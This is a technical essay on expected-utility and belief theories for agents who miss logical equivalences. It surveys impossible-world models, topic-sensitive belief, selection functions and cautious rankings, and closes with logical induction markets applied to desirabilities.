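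This works only if the agent's reasoning has a certain structure. Say that a piece of information I is at least as informative as J if learning J as well as I would leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Lipman's construction requires this relation to be transitive, which excludes many people with limited time. A student may be able to prove a lemma from some premises, and a theorem when given the lemma, but not the theorem from the premises alone. The construction also requires that if I is at least as informative as J and as K, it is at least as informative as the two together. This excludes anyone who could draw either conclusion but never combines them. If the agent meets both conditions, has a utility function for each piece of information and satisfies one further technical condition, its choices maximise expected utility on the enlarged set of states.

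Constructive decision theory needs only one preference relation, but the agent has to rank programs. Lipman's agent ranks ordinary acts, but an observer has to know the agent's preferences after every possible piece of information, and these would be very hard to find out.

Lipman derives beliefs from choices, as do Blume, Easley and Halpern, but Cozic's *Impossible States at Work* (2006) starts with beliefs. It adds probabilities to models with impossible states, proves that a set of axioms captures these models completely, and then uses the weaker model of belief in theories of choice. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the states where it is true, so if A is true and A' is false in an impossible state with probability 0.05, A can have probability 0.5 and A' 0.45. Cozic's later tutorial, *Models of Beliefs for Boundedly Rational Agents*, argues that impossible states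 can also model people who are unaware of some possibilities. There are other ways to drop logical omniscience, and the choice among them matters more in decision theory than elsewhere. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares impossible worlds with three alternatives and finds that all four are equally expressive in some settings, but not in general once probabilities are involved.

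### How much the theory rules out

The states in Lipman's theory and in constructive decision theory are artefacts of the representation. An observer sees the organiser choose X over renting and renting over Y, and the impossible world is one way to summarise those choices. We needn't suppose that the organiser has ever imagined a world where a guest has paid and has no seat, yet everyone who has paid has a seat.

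An agent's preferences often don't determine its credences either. Suppose an agent has only two primitive choices, a and b, and one test t. It ranks a first, then "if t then a else b", then "if t then b else a", and b last. Its credence in t could be any number above 0.5, and the utilities could be any numbers that put a above b. Lipman's proof uses the same freedom in choosing payoffs. In one version, all the states with positive probability are equally likely and utility is the amount of money, so the representation fits the agent's preferences entirely through the payoffs assigned to the impossible worlds.

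This undermines one of the more attractive ideas in *Constructive Decision Theory*, that we can measure framing bias by the agent's credence that exactly one of two equivalent tests is true. For the organiser that credence is 0.05, but it could just as well be 0.9 if we change the utilities to compensate and let the value of renting the hall vary between states.

We can determine the credences by adding lotteries, and prizes such as money that are equally valuable whichever tests are true. Blume, Easley and Halpern have a separate theorem for this case. To measure the organiser's credence in the impossible world, we could offer the program "if A, then (if A', then nothing, else $100), else nothing" and find the lottery for $100 that the organiser likes equally well. If that lottery has a 5% chance of winning, the credence is 0.05. But this program puts A and A' next to each other, so the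 offer might lead the organiser to notice that they are equivalent.

A more serious worry is that the theory excludes very little. Suppose researchers describe surgery and radiation in fifty equivalent ways, and someone's fifty choices follow no pattern. We can represent this person with fifty equally likely states. In each state, exactly one of the descriptions is true, and the treatment the person chose under that description has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. All fifty choices then maximise expected utility. These states are all impossible, but the theory allows impossible states.

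Even without impossible worlds, expected utility theory is hard to refute if we can choose the states. *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* (2016), by Grabiszewski, starts from the premise that nobody can observe the states an agent has in mind. If the theory fails with one set of states, we should check whether it would succeed with another. According to the 2021 revision of *Constructive Decision Theory*, Grabiszewski shows that some set of states always works in a finite problem if preferences are complete, transitive and monotone. Lipman shows something similar for agents who recognise every logical equivalence but violate the sure-thing principle. Under mild conditions, they also maximise expected utility once we add enough states, so needing extra states isn't a reliable sign of poor logic.

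Cancellation excludes the traveller with the odd plans for Saturday and anyone with cyclic preferences. It also requires perfect reasoning about "if", "then" and "else". An agent must be indifferent between "take the bus" and "if it rains, take the bus; otherwise, take the bus", even if it reasons badly about the tests. The version with lotteries likewise requires the agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Blume, Easley and Halpern hope to relax this in later work. It is hard to see why an agent should be allowed to make any mistake about "and" but none about "if".

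The theory can't accurately represent someone who has noticed an equivalence and still prefers one wording. If AX includes the equivalence, the preference violates cancellation, and if we leave it out, the preference is permissible but we have misdescribed the agent as ignorant. Lipman says in a note that he isn't opposed to studying people who knowingly react to wording, but that his model doesn't cover them. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Eriksson and others on a game where one player can turn down another's offer, leaving both with nothing. Players did this more often when the option was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff", apparently because the words changed what they thought was morally right. We could treat the two labels as separate primitive choices and find utilities that fit, but this would only record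 that people reacted to the words.

The theory rules out many more choices if we decide what belongs in AX before looking at the choices people make. We could ask patients whether "90 of the 100 will live" means that 10 will die. Nearly all of them would presumably say yes, and anyone who then chose surgery under one description and radiation under the other would violate cancellation. The 2021 revision suggests the reverse, which is to assume that people maximise expected utility and use their choices to test hypotheses about AX. Either approach is reasonable, but the same choices can't test both what is in AX and whether people maximise expected utility. Without independent evidence about AX, constructive decision theory is a flexible way to describe choices but not much of a theory of rational choice. It does prove Savage's suspicion wrong, since an agent can miss logical equivalences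 and still maximise expected utility without any paradox.

An expected utility theory for agents who miss equivalences doesn't tell us which equivalences they ought to see. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, point out that if we drop the laws of probability, nothing prevents someone from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. An impossible world where "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is false allows the same pattern of confidence. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, finds it easy to model agents who can't make even the simplest deductions, by including worlds with no logical constraints, but much harder to model agents with moderate logical ability.

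Cancellation implies that indifference is transitive, so a theory that includes it cannot require indifference only between obviously equivalent programs. If every step of a long proof is obvious, an agent that is indifferent at each step must also be indifferent between the first line and the last, even if their equivalence is hard for a logician to see. Elga and Rayo give the same argument for credences.

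## How much logic the objects of preference should respect

Constructive decision theory lets an agent miss almost any logical equivalence, which is partly why it rules out so few choices. A stricter theory has to specify which sentences count as the same object of preference. Treating these objects as sets of possible worlds merges too many sentences, while treating them as strings of symbols merges none, not even "it's windy and rainy" and "it's rainy and windy", which seem to mean the same thing. Finding the right level between these extremes is the problem of fineness, or *granularity*.

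There may be no single right level of fineness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality compares "Lois Lane knows that ..." with "... because Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim", each of which makes a distinction that the other ignores. Lois can know that Clark is in New York without knowing that Superman is, but if Clark is there because he loves the Guggenheim, then Superman is there for the same reason. Lois also knows that Clark loves the Guggenheim if and only if she knows that the sentence "Clark loves the Guggenheim" is true. But the sentence is true because Clark loves the Guggenheim, while his loving it doesn't explain itself. So even if we knew how fine-grained the objects of belief should be, it wouldn't follow that the objects of preference should be equally fine-grained.

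### What extra distinctions cost

Two yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain and whether it will be windy, give four worlds and fifteen propositions that aren't contradictions. A Jeffrey agent needs a credence and a desirability for each of the four worlds, and the averaging rule supplies the other eleven desirabilities. An agent that values strings has infinitely many sentences about rain and wind to value, and the averaging rule covers only disjunctions. Even a contract with ten clauses has 3,628,800 versions that differ only in the order of the clauses.

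Extra distinctions also make it harder to generalize from known preferences. If an agent likes a contract, we can normally predict that it will like the same contract with the clauses rearranged. Without some rule that connects the two versions, we would have to ask about the second, and the agent would have to evaluate it separately. Each difference in value between equivalent descriptions also gives framing another way to affect the agent's choices, and gives a trader another chance to charge it for rewording.

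Impossible worlds add a different kind of excess, because most of the propositions constructed from possible and impossible worlds are inexpressible (Elliott 2019, *Impossible worlds and partial belief*). For example, if ten sentences can be true or false in any combination, there are 1,024 worlds and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of worlds, but the ten sentences express only ten of those sets.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson doubts the reliability of the intuitions behind many fine distinctions. People accept "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" but not "Vera is a female fox because she is a vixen", although "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. Williamson calls it *overfitting* to complicate a theory of meaning just to match such reactions. His critics dispute both the psychology and the conclusion, but the warning applies to preferences too. Someone who reacts more warmly to "ninety will live"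 than to "ten will not live" may not value anything the second sentence leaves out.

### Checking for equivalence

An agent might try to respect every equivalence by checking which sentences are equivalent before assigning them values. In propositional logic, two sentences are equivalent if they have the same truth value in every row of a truth table. A table for n basic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, so thirty basic sentences require over a billion.

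There are often shortcuts, but the general problem of deciding whether two sentences are equivalent is *coNP-complete*. If they are not equivalent, a single row of the truth table where they differ is a short proof of this. Every other problem whose "no" answers have short proofs can be translated efficiently into this one. A method that solved it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grew no faster than some fixed power of the sentences' length, would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

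Equivalence is harder to check in first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that validity in first-order logic is *undecidable*. It follows that equivalence is undecidable too, meaning that no program can take any two sentences and always stop with the right answer. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually confirm any equivalence that holds, but it may search forever if the sentences aren't equivalent.

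An agent can satisfy invariance without checking any equivalences if it considers only a few worlds. Suppose it gives credence to only a thousand worlds and knows which basic sentences are true in each. It can value a sentence by averaging the values of the worlds where the sentence is true, and equivalent sentences automatically get the same value. But this agent is certain that the actual world is one of the thousand, and it has no value for a consistent sentence that is false in all of them. To allow for every logical possibility with n basic sentences, it would need to consider all 2ⁿ worlds.

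### Adding the subject matter

Perhaps the objects of preference should be sets of worlds paired with topics. Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, take the content of a sentence to be the set of worlds where it is true together with its *topic*, or what it is about. "John is tall and handsome" is about John's height and looks, and so is "John is handsome or tall". The words "not", "and" and "or" have no topic of their own, so a sentence's topic is the combined topic of its basic sentences.

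In *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, Berto (2018) had already used topics to describe how people change their minds. In his account, an agent believes B after learning A if B's topic is part of A's and B is true in the most plausible worlds where A is true. So someone told they have a 60% chance of succeeding can form different beliefs from someone told they have a 40% chance of failing.

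The later theory adds a distinction between beliefs that are active in working memory and beliefs that the agent has merely stored. Memory consists of finitely many cells, each with some information and a topic. One cell is active at a time. The truth conditions are:

- The agent *actively* believes A if A is true in every world compatible with the active cell's information, and A's topic is part of that cell's topic.
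- The agent *passively* believes A if A is true in every world compatible with the information in all the cells together, and A's topic is part of their combined topic.

Suppose a doctor is thinking about survival, and the active cell implies that some patients should have an operation with a 90% one-month survival rate. The doctor actively believes this. The sentence "These patients should have an operation with a 10% first-month mortality" is true in the same worlds, but the doctor doesn't actively believe it because mortality isn't part of the active cell's topic. The doctor may still have stored beliefs about mortality, including the belief that the two sentences are equivalent. If the doctor starts thinking about both topics, they will actively believe both sentences or neither. The theory therefore describes people who aren't thinking about an equivalence. It doesn't describe people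 who have compared two equivalent descriptions and still prefer one.

Within a topic, the agent's logic is perfect. The concert organiser's two guarantees for a single guest are "if she has paid, she has a seat" and "it is not the case that she has paid and has no seat". Both are about whether she has paid and whether she has a seat, and they are true in the same worlds. An organiser who believes one must believe the other, so this theory can't represent the organiser's mistake. This is deliberate, because Berto and Özgün think that typical framing effects don't come from difficult logic. But perfect logic causes trouble when two stored cells contradict each other. No world is compatible with both, so the agent passively believes every sentence on any topic it understands.

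This is a logic of belief, with no credences or desirabilities. If we assigned a desirability to each pairing of a set of worlds with a topic, we could keep the averaging rule, but we would have to give up unpacking whenever it introduced a new topic. An agent that isn't thinking about cramp might value "I swim" at 10 but "I swim and get cramp, or I swim and do not get cramp" at 7. This is psychologically plausible, but someone would still have to decide which topics the agent should consider before it chooses, and the theory has no rule for that. It also has no rule for when two basic sentences share a topic, which is one of the criticisms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

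### Choosing a default way to make a sentence true

Descriptions of actions usually leave a lot out. A law that raises the minimum wage to $15 doesn't specify whether any businesses will close. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends constructive decision theory to such cases. Its basic actions have the form do(A), meaning that the agent somehow makes A true. A *selection function* fills in the rest by choosing, for each state, the "closest" state where A is true. What counts as closest depends on the agent.

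Suppose a policymaker thinks that raising the wage will cost no jobs if the economy is strong but will cost some if it is weak. The chance of a strong economy is 0.6. A higher wage is worth 8 without job losses and 2 with them, and leaving the wage alone is worth 5. (The numbers are illustrative.) Then

do(raise the wage): 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

if the economy is strong, do(raise the wage): 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

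Another policymaker with the same credences and utilities might disagree simply because they expect job losses in a strong economy too.

An observer can work out the selection function from the agent's preferences. If the agent is indifferent in some state between do(X or Y) and do(X), where X and Y are complete descriptions, then X is at least as close to that state as Y. Given the current state, "I visit the Getty or the Museum of Jurassic Technology" has the value of whichever visit the agent treats as the default, whereas Jeffrey's averaging rule would give it a value between those of the two visits.

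The representation theorem says that a complete ranking has an expected utility representation of this kind if it satisfies cancellation and three further axioms:

- *Centering*: making A true only when it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
- *Specificity*: suppose A is equivalent to "A₁ or ... or Aₙ". Given a complete description of the current state, there is some Aᵢ such that the agent is indifferent between do(Aᵢ) and do(B) for every B that follows from Aᵢ and implies A, including A itself.
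- *Transitivity of closeness*: if X is at least as close as Y, and Y is at least as close as Z, then X is at least as close as Z.

When n is 1, A is equivalent to A₁, so specificity requires the agent to be indifferent between do(A) and do(A₁) in every state. With cancellation, this makes it indifferent between them overall, so the agent can't make a mistake in propositional logic. Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that an agent might react differently to "every citizen will be paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner will pay employees at least $15 an hour". Their axioms allow this only if the agent's language treats the two as separate basic sentences, or builds them from different ones, because the agent can then fail to connect those parts of its vocabulary.

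The theorem provides numbers, but the agent must rank actions for every complete description and every pair of them. Ten basic sentences give 1,024 descriptions and 523,776 pairs. The probabilities are also largely arbitrary, for the same reason as in constructive decision theory.

A default can be chosen without reference to language. In *Deontic modality based on preference* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2014), an agent prefers A to B if the closest world where A is true has a higher utility than the closest world where B is true. The function that selects the closest world takes a set of worlds as input, so equivalent sentences have the same value, unless they are impossible, in which case they have none.

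### Ranking descriptions by their worst instances

Someone who negotiates a contract may prefer to assume the worst. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, show when an agent's preferences over descriptions have this form. Their agent has a complete and transitive ranking of descriptions, where a ≽ b means that a is at least as good as b and a ≻ b means that a is strictly better. There are two axioms:

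1. If a is at least as specific as b, then a ≽ b.
2. If a ≻ b and a' ≻ b, then (a or a') ≻ b.

The theorem says that a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if we can find a set of outcomes, a ranking of those outcomes, and a rule for which outcomes fit each description, such that

a ≽ b exactly when, for every outcome that fits a, some outcome that fits b is no better.

The rule has to respect "and" and "or", so an outcome fits "a or b" if it fits at least one of them. If every description has a worst outcome, the cautious agent compares only the worst outcomes. Suppose a crisp apple is worth 8, a bruised apple 3, a ripe banana 6 and an overripe banana 4. This agent prefers "a banana" to "an apple", because the worst banana is worth 4 and the worst apple 3. An agent that averaged the values with equal credences would prefer "an apple", which averages 5.5, to "a banana", which averages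 5.

Axiom 1 means that extra conditions never make a description worse. "An apple that someone has dropped" is at least as good as "an apple", because the agent already allowed for the worst apple when it valued "an apple". Less comfortably, a contradictory description is at least as good as every other description, because no outcome fits it, and therefore no bad one. An agent that used this rule to choose between long contracts would first have to find the ones with hidden contradictions, which is as hard as checking whether two descriptions are logically equivalent.

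The descriptions must form a *distributive lattice*, a structure in which "and" and "or" obey some familiar laws. For example, "A and B" is the same description as "B and A", and "A, or both A and B" is the same as "A". Descriptions needn't have negations, which is useful if "apple" makes sense but "non-apple" doesn't. If the lattice is a Boolean algebra, all propositionally equivalent descriptions count as the same. If it is a *Heyting algebra*, which corresponds to the weaker intuitionistic logic, "not not A" can differ from "A". In this logic, the organiser's first guarantee implies the second, but not the other way round.

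The result is a ranking without credences. The agent can't use it to decide whether a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking, because the ranking depends only on whether the bad outcome fits the description.

### Requiring only the easy steps

None of these theories distinguishes between easy and hard equivalences, though we probably want one that does. An agent that doesn't see that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" seems incompetent, but one that misses an equivalence that is hard to prove does not. A natural proposal is to keep impossible worlds but exclude the *blatantly* impossible ones, where a single step of ordinary logic leads to a contradiction.

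Bjerring proved that this doesn't work if every world is complete, meaning that it contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. The organiser's mistake shows why. Take the impossible world where "if she has paid, she has a seat" is true but "it is not the case that she has paid and has no seat" is false. Unless it contradicts itself immediately, this world contains "she has paid and has no seat". It must also settle whether she has paid and whether she has a seat:

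- If she hasn't paid, this contradicts "she has paid and has no seat" in one step.
- If she has a seat, this also contradicts "she has paid and has no seat" in one step.
- If she has paid and has no seat, the first guarantee implies in one step that she has one.

Every option is blatantly impossible, and the same is true of any complete impossible world. If a complete world contains no one-step contradictions, the truth value of each complex sentence must depend on its parts exactly as the truth tables require. Working up from the shortest sentences, we can then show that its sentences are jointly consistent, so the world is possible. To model an agent that misses some equivalences, we therefore need either blatantly impossible worlds or incomplete ones. Bjerring leaves open the use of incomplete worlds. For example, the organiser's impossible world is less absurd if it doesn't settle which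 guests have paid.

Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* gives a simpler argument that doesn't need worlds. An agent that believes everything that follows from its beliefs in one easy step must believe everything it could ever prove from them. This is the belief version of Elga and Rayo's point about long proofs. A weaker logic wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would still believe everything that follows in that logic.

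They reply by distinguishing between what an agent believes and what it can quickly work out. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, can immediately say "yes" when asked whether the streets are wet, but may not have believed it before being asked. In the formal theory, if a conclusion follows from an agent's beliefs in n steps, the agent can come to believe it within n steps. The steps add up, so if it takes one step to reach p, two to reach "if p then q" and one more to combine them, the agent can reach q in four. An agent that can manage only three steps at a time may not see that q is true, but that doesn't make it incompetent.

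The philosopher Mark Jago offers a different reply, accepting that an agent without logical omniscience must miss some easy consequence of its beliefs but holding that it is always indeterminate which one, just as it is hard to say where red ends in a gradual series of colours. Bjerring and Skipper object that this doesn't explain how the agent can answer "yes" to each easy question. They also describe a simple machine that can apply only one rule, once, so it can reach exactly one new conclusion. If it hasn't drawn that conclusion, it is clear which one it has missed. Their own explanation is better because it covers what the agent does when someone asks.

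For preferences, the same idea would require an agent to be able to equalise the values of two sentences when there is a short proof that they are equivalent. The values needn't be equal before the agent looks for the proof. The agent could value the first and last lines of a long proof differently, even though it would value any two neighbouring lines equally as soon as it compared them. The requirement therefore doesn't imply logical omniscience, but only because the agent's values can change while it thinks. Cancellation and the other axioms for expected utility apply to a single fixed ranking, so they don't determine how such an agent should choose.

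### Comparing the proposals

The table uses three test cases. "Same" means that the two sentences must have the same value or, in the two theories of belief, that the agent must believe both or neither.

| Proposal | "A and B", "B and A" | The organiser's guarantees | 90% survival, 10% mortality | What the agent can maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds | same | same | same | expected desirability |
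| Berto and Özgün | same | same | can differ | nothing, since it covers only belief |
| Bjorndahl and Halpern | same | same | can differ if the basic sentences differ | expected utility |
| Osherson and Weinstein | same | same | same | utility of the closest world |
| Piermont and Pivato | same | depends on the lattice | depends on the lattice | position in a ranking by worst outcomes |
| Bjerring and Skipper | can differ until the agent thinks | can differ until the agent thinks | can differ until the agent thinks | nothing, since it covers only belief |

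None of these proposals both separates the organiser's two guarantees and gives the agent an expected value to maximise. Bjorndahl and Halpern come closest to a usable theory of choice, but their agent can overlook an equivalence only when its vocabulary hides it. Bjerring and Skipper give the most realistic account of limited logical ability, but it has no credences or utilities. Constructive decision theory with impossible worlds has both credences and utilities, but it rules out very little.

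## Learning which sentences are equivalent: logical induction

The concert organiser valued one wording of the guarantee at 12 and the other at 8 because they gave a credence of 0.05 to "A and not A'", which cannot be true. A proof of this would reduce that credence to zero. But the organiser needs some credence in the meantime, and the laws of probability can't guide that choice because they require zero even before the proof is found.

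### Credences before the proof

Hacking's 1967 remedy counts as possible anything the agent doesn't know to be false. Until the organiser knows that A implies A', the remedy permits them to give some credence to "A and not A'", but it gives no guidance on how much, so 0.05 and 0.4 are equally acceptable.

*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) approaches the problem through an example from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Einstein was already certain of the oddity, so it couldn't raise his confidence in the theory. His confidence rose when he discovered that the theory implied the oddity, and a logically omniscient agent can't make such a discovery.

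Garber's remedy is to use a small language for each problem and to treat "A entails A'" as a basic sentence, with no internal structure. The laws of probability constrain only combinations of basic sentences, so the agent can have any credence in this one. To give "entails" some content, Garber requires the agent to give no credence to "A, and A entails A', but not A'". When the organiser learns that A entails A' and updates in the ordinary way, their credence in "A and not A'" falls to zero. Just telling the organiser to make their credences consistent again would be less informative, because they have 0.5 in A and 0.45 in A' and could lower the first, raise the second or move both to some other number.

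Garber proves that an agent can obey the rule and still have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "A entails B", including "A entails A", unless A is a tautology and B a contradiction. But tautologies of the small language must have credence 1, so the organiser can doubt that the two guarantees are equivalent only if that language doesn't represent the fact that both are about who has paid and who has a seat. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like this can't even solve the problem about old evidence.

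Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that an agent with limited resources should assign credences to a limited set of sentences and respect the logical relations it can establish among them. This leaves open what credence the agent should give a sentence when first adding it to the set.

None of these proposals requires the organiser to learn from experience. If a hundred similar pairs of guarantees have all turned out to be equivalent, the organiser should presumably expect the next pair to be equivalent too, even without a proof.

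### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) identifies a single requirement that leads to this kind of learning. It treats credences as prices in a market that opens every day, forever.

On day n, each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Anyone can buy or sell at these prices.

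A *deductive process* outputs theorems gradually and never withdraws any. For example, on day n it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a rule for choosing how many shares of which sentences to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. Only efficient traders matter, meaning those that compute their strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

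Last, we need a way to evaluate traders before anyone knows which sentences are true. On any day, we can calculate a trader's net worth under each way of labeling the sentences "true" or "false" that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these net worths, taken over all days and all such labelings, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

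Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked about $5. After that, every share it buys is certain to be worth a dollar, so it gains 50 cents a day forever.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. Prices that satisfy it form a *logical inductor*. Unlike an ordinary Dutch book argument, the criterion allows sure losses, as long as no efficient trader can make those losses grow without bound while risking only a bounded amount.

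MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also models fair bets on unproven statements and considers arbitrage by traders with limited computing resources. MacFie remarks that if mathematicians accepted "semi-rigorous" proofs, which fall short of certainty, some subjectivity would be unavoidable. Logical inductors also involve some subjectivity, since two of them can satisfy the criterion and disagree on any particular day.

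### How the algorithm sets prices

It isn't obvious that any prices satisfy the criterion, because traders react to them. For example, the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it then and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. If a trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, then at some price in between it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

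The algorithm has three parts:

1. It goes through a list of all efficient traders, considering more of them each day, and changes each one's orders so that the trader stays within a budget.
2. It adds their orders together to make one large trader, weighted so that if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large one could too.
3. It works out what the large trader is about to do and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

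A computer can carry out every step, so computable logical inductors exist for any deductive process. But finding the prices takes an enormous amount of computation. If the large trader's orders concerned only 20 sentences, a computer trying every possible list of prices in whole cents would have to check 101²⁰ lists, or about 10⁴⁰. The real algorithm needs finer prices for more sentences as time goes on. Requiring it to resist only faster and simpler traders would reduce the computation but make it worse at spotting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

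### What happens to an equivalent pair

From here on, two sentences φ and ψ are equivalent if the theory behind the deductive process proves "φ if and only if ψ". If that theory is Peano arithmetic, this includes equivalences that depend on facts about numbers as well as those that depend only on logic.

Suppose the process has published the equivalence of φ and ψ, but φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 60. A trader can buy the cheaper sentence and sell the more expensive one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that does this with φ and "not not φ". The number of shares it trades equals the price gap in dollars, so with a gap of 20 cents it buys a fifth of a share of the cheaper sentence and sells the same amount of the other. It receives 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents, and the payouts on its shares cancel out whether the sentences are true or false. If the gap halves every day, it earns the following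 amounts.

| Day | Price of φ | Price of ψ | Profit that day | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40¢ | 60¢ | 4¢ | 4¢ |
| 2 | 45¢ | 55¢ | 1¢ | 5¢ |
| 3 | 47.5¢ | 52.5¢ | 0.25¢ | 5.25¢ |
| 4 | 48.75¢ | 51.25¢ | 0.06¢ | 5.31¢ |

The total never reaches 5.34 cents, so this trader doesn't exploit the market. If the gap had stayed at 20 cents, the trader would have made 4 cents a day forever.

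Even halving the gap every day isn't enough. Another trader could make the same trades but multiply its stakes by four each day. It would earn 4 cents every day without limit, and it would risk nothing, because the theorem is already public. So once the process has published an equivalence, the gap must eventually shrink faster than any fixed percentage a day. But the criterion sets no deadline, so this may take a trillion days to happen.

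The prices of two equivalent sentences must therefore converge to the same number. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that every price converges to a limit and that these limits obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a limit price of 1, their negations have a limit price of 0, and a sentence's limit price is never higher than that of a sentence it implies.

The part of this result about theorems is easy to achieve, since an agent could give every sentence a credence of zero until it appeared on the published list. Unlike such an agent, logical inductors can recognise equivalences before anyone has proved them.

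Suppose two slow programs calculate the same digits in different ways. For each n, let φₙ be "the first program outputs 7 on input n" and ψₙ be "the second program outputs 7 on input n". These sentences are easy to write down, but proving the nth pair equivalent may require running both programs, which could take until day 2ⁿ, and there may be no general proof that the programs always agree. Still, the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Pₙ(ψₙ) must approach zero as n increases. On day 100, the market prices the hundredth pair about equally if it has learned the pattern by then, although the proof may not appear until day 2¹⁰⁰.

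To see why, suppose that the gap is at least 10 cents for infinitely many pairs. A trader can wait for such a pair, buy one share of the cheaper sentence, sell one share of the more expensive one, and gain at least 10 cents. Until the proof of equivalence appears, the trader could lose up to 90 cents, since nothing published so far rules out that the cheaper sentence is false and the more expensive one true. Once the proof appears, the profit is safe and the trader moves on to another pair. It never has more than one pair at risk, but its profits grow without limit.

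The prices of the two sentences can converge even if no one knows whether they are true. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, both prices approach 10 cents, because one digit in ten is a 7.

If the theory can't prove the general claim that the two programs agree on every input, the claim's limit price stays below $1, however many instances the market gets right. This is partly because an algorithm sets the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can approach credences that are consistent even in a weak sense while also avoiding certainty without proof and becoming certain of a universal claim as its instances come in. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies limits on computable inductive logics.

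The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, even though anyone could get shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for free that day. The same is true if we change the prices on any finite number of days. So even if an observer saw an agent's credences in φ and ψ differ by 50 cents every day for a million days, that record couldn't show that the agent violated the criterion.

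### From prices to values

To apply this to values, we need expectations as well as credences. Garrabrant and colleagues define a *logically uncertain variable* as a formula that the theory proves to be true of exactly one number. "The output of this program on input 7" is an example, if the program always halts. We may not know the number, and it can depend on facts that the theory doesn't settle. For any sentence φ, the variable 1(φ) equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

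For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is an average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + ... + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")) / n

On day 4, for instance, the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" might be 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expectation is then 2.4/4 = 0.6. This formula always gives a result between 0 and 1. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible value of X by its probability and adding the results, might give more than 1, because a market that hasn't yet learned that X has only one value could put high prices on several values at once.

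In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski replaces the utility function with this kind of variable. U denotes the agent's utility, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Jeffrey's desirability of φ is the expected utility given that φ is true. The natural version for day n is

desₙ(φ) = Eₙ(U × 1(φ)) / Pₙ(φ)

Let φ and ψ be equivalent. Then:

1. The theory proves that U × 1(φ) and U × 1(ψ) are the same number, since 1(φ) and 1(ψ) are equal. The two numerators therefore have the same limit.
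2. The two denominators have the same limit too, because the prices of equivalent sentences converge.
3. That limit is above zero unless the theory refutes φ. If the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. It would spend at most a dollar, but the shares could still turn out to be worth any amount.

So desₙ(φ) and desₙ(ψ) converge to the same value unless the theory refutes φ. This exception is harmless, because contradictions have no desirability in Jeffrey's theory either. In the limit, the agent obeys the averaging rule and values all equivalent sentences equally, though at any finite stage it can value them differently.

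The result is weaker for a sequence of pairs like the ones about the two programs. Write a and b for the numerators on day n, and p and q for the credences in φₙ and ψₙ. Some algebra gives

a/p − b/q = (a − b)/p + (b/q) × (q − p)/p

If desirabilities stay between 0 and 1, the gap in value is at most (|a − b| + |p − q|)/p. By the theorems, |a − b| and |p − q| both approach zero. If p stays above some fixed positive number, the gap in value therefore approaches zero too. But if p also approaches zero, the gap may not shrink at all. In this table, the two sentences always have equal credences, and the second numerator is too small by 0.001 in every row.

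| Credence in each sentence | Numerators | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.299 | 0.6 and 0.598 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 and 0.005 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.0012 and 0.0002 | 0.6 and 0.1 |

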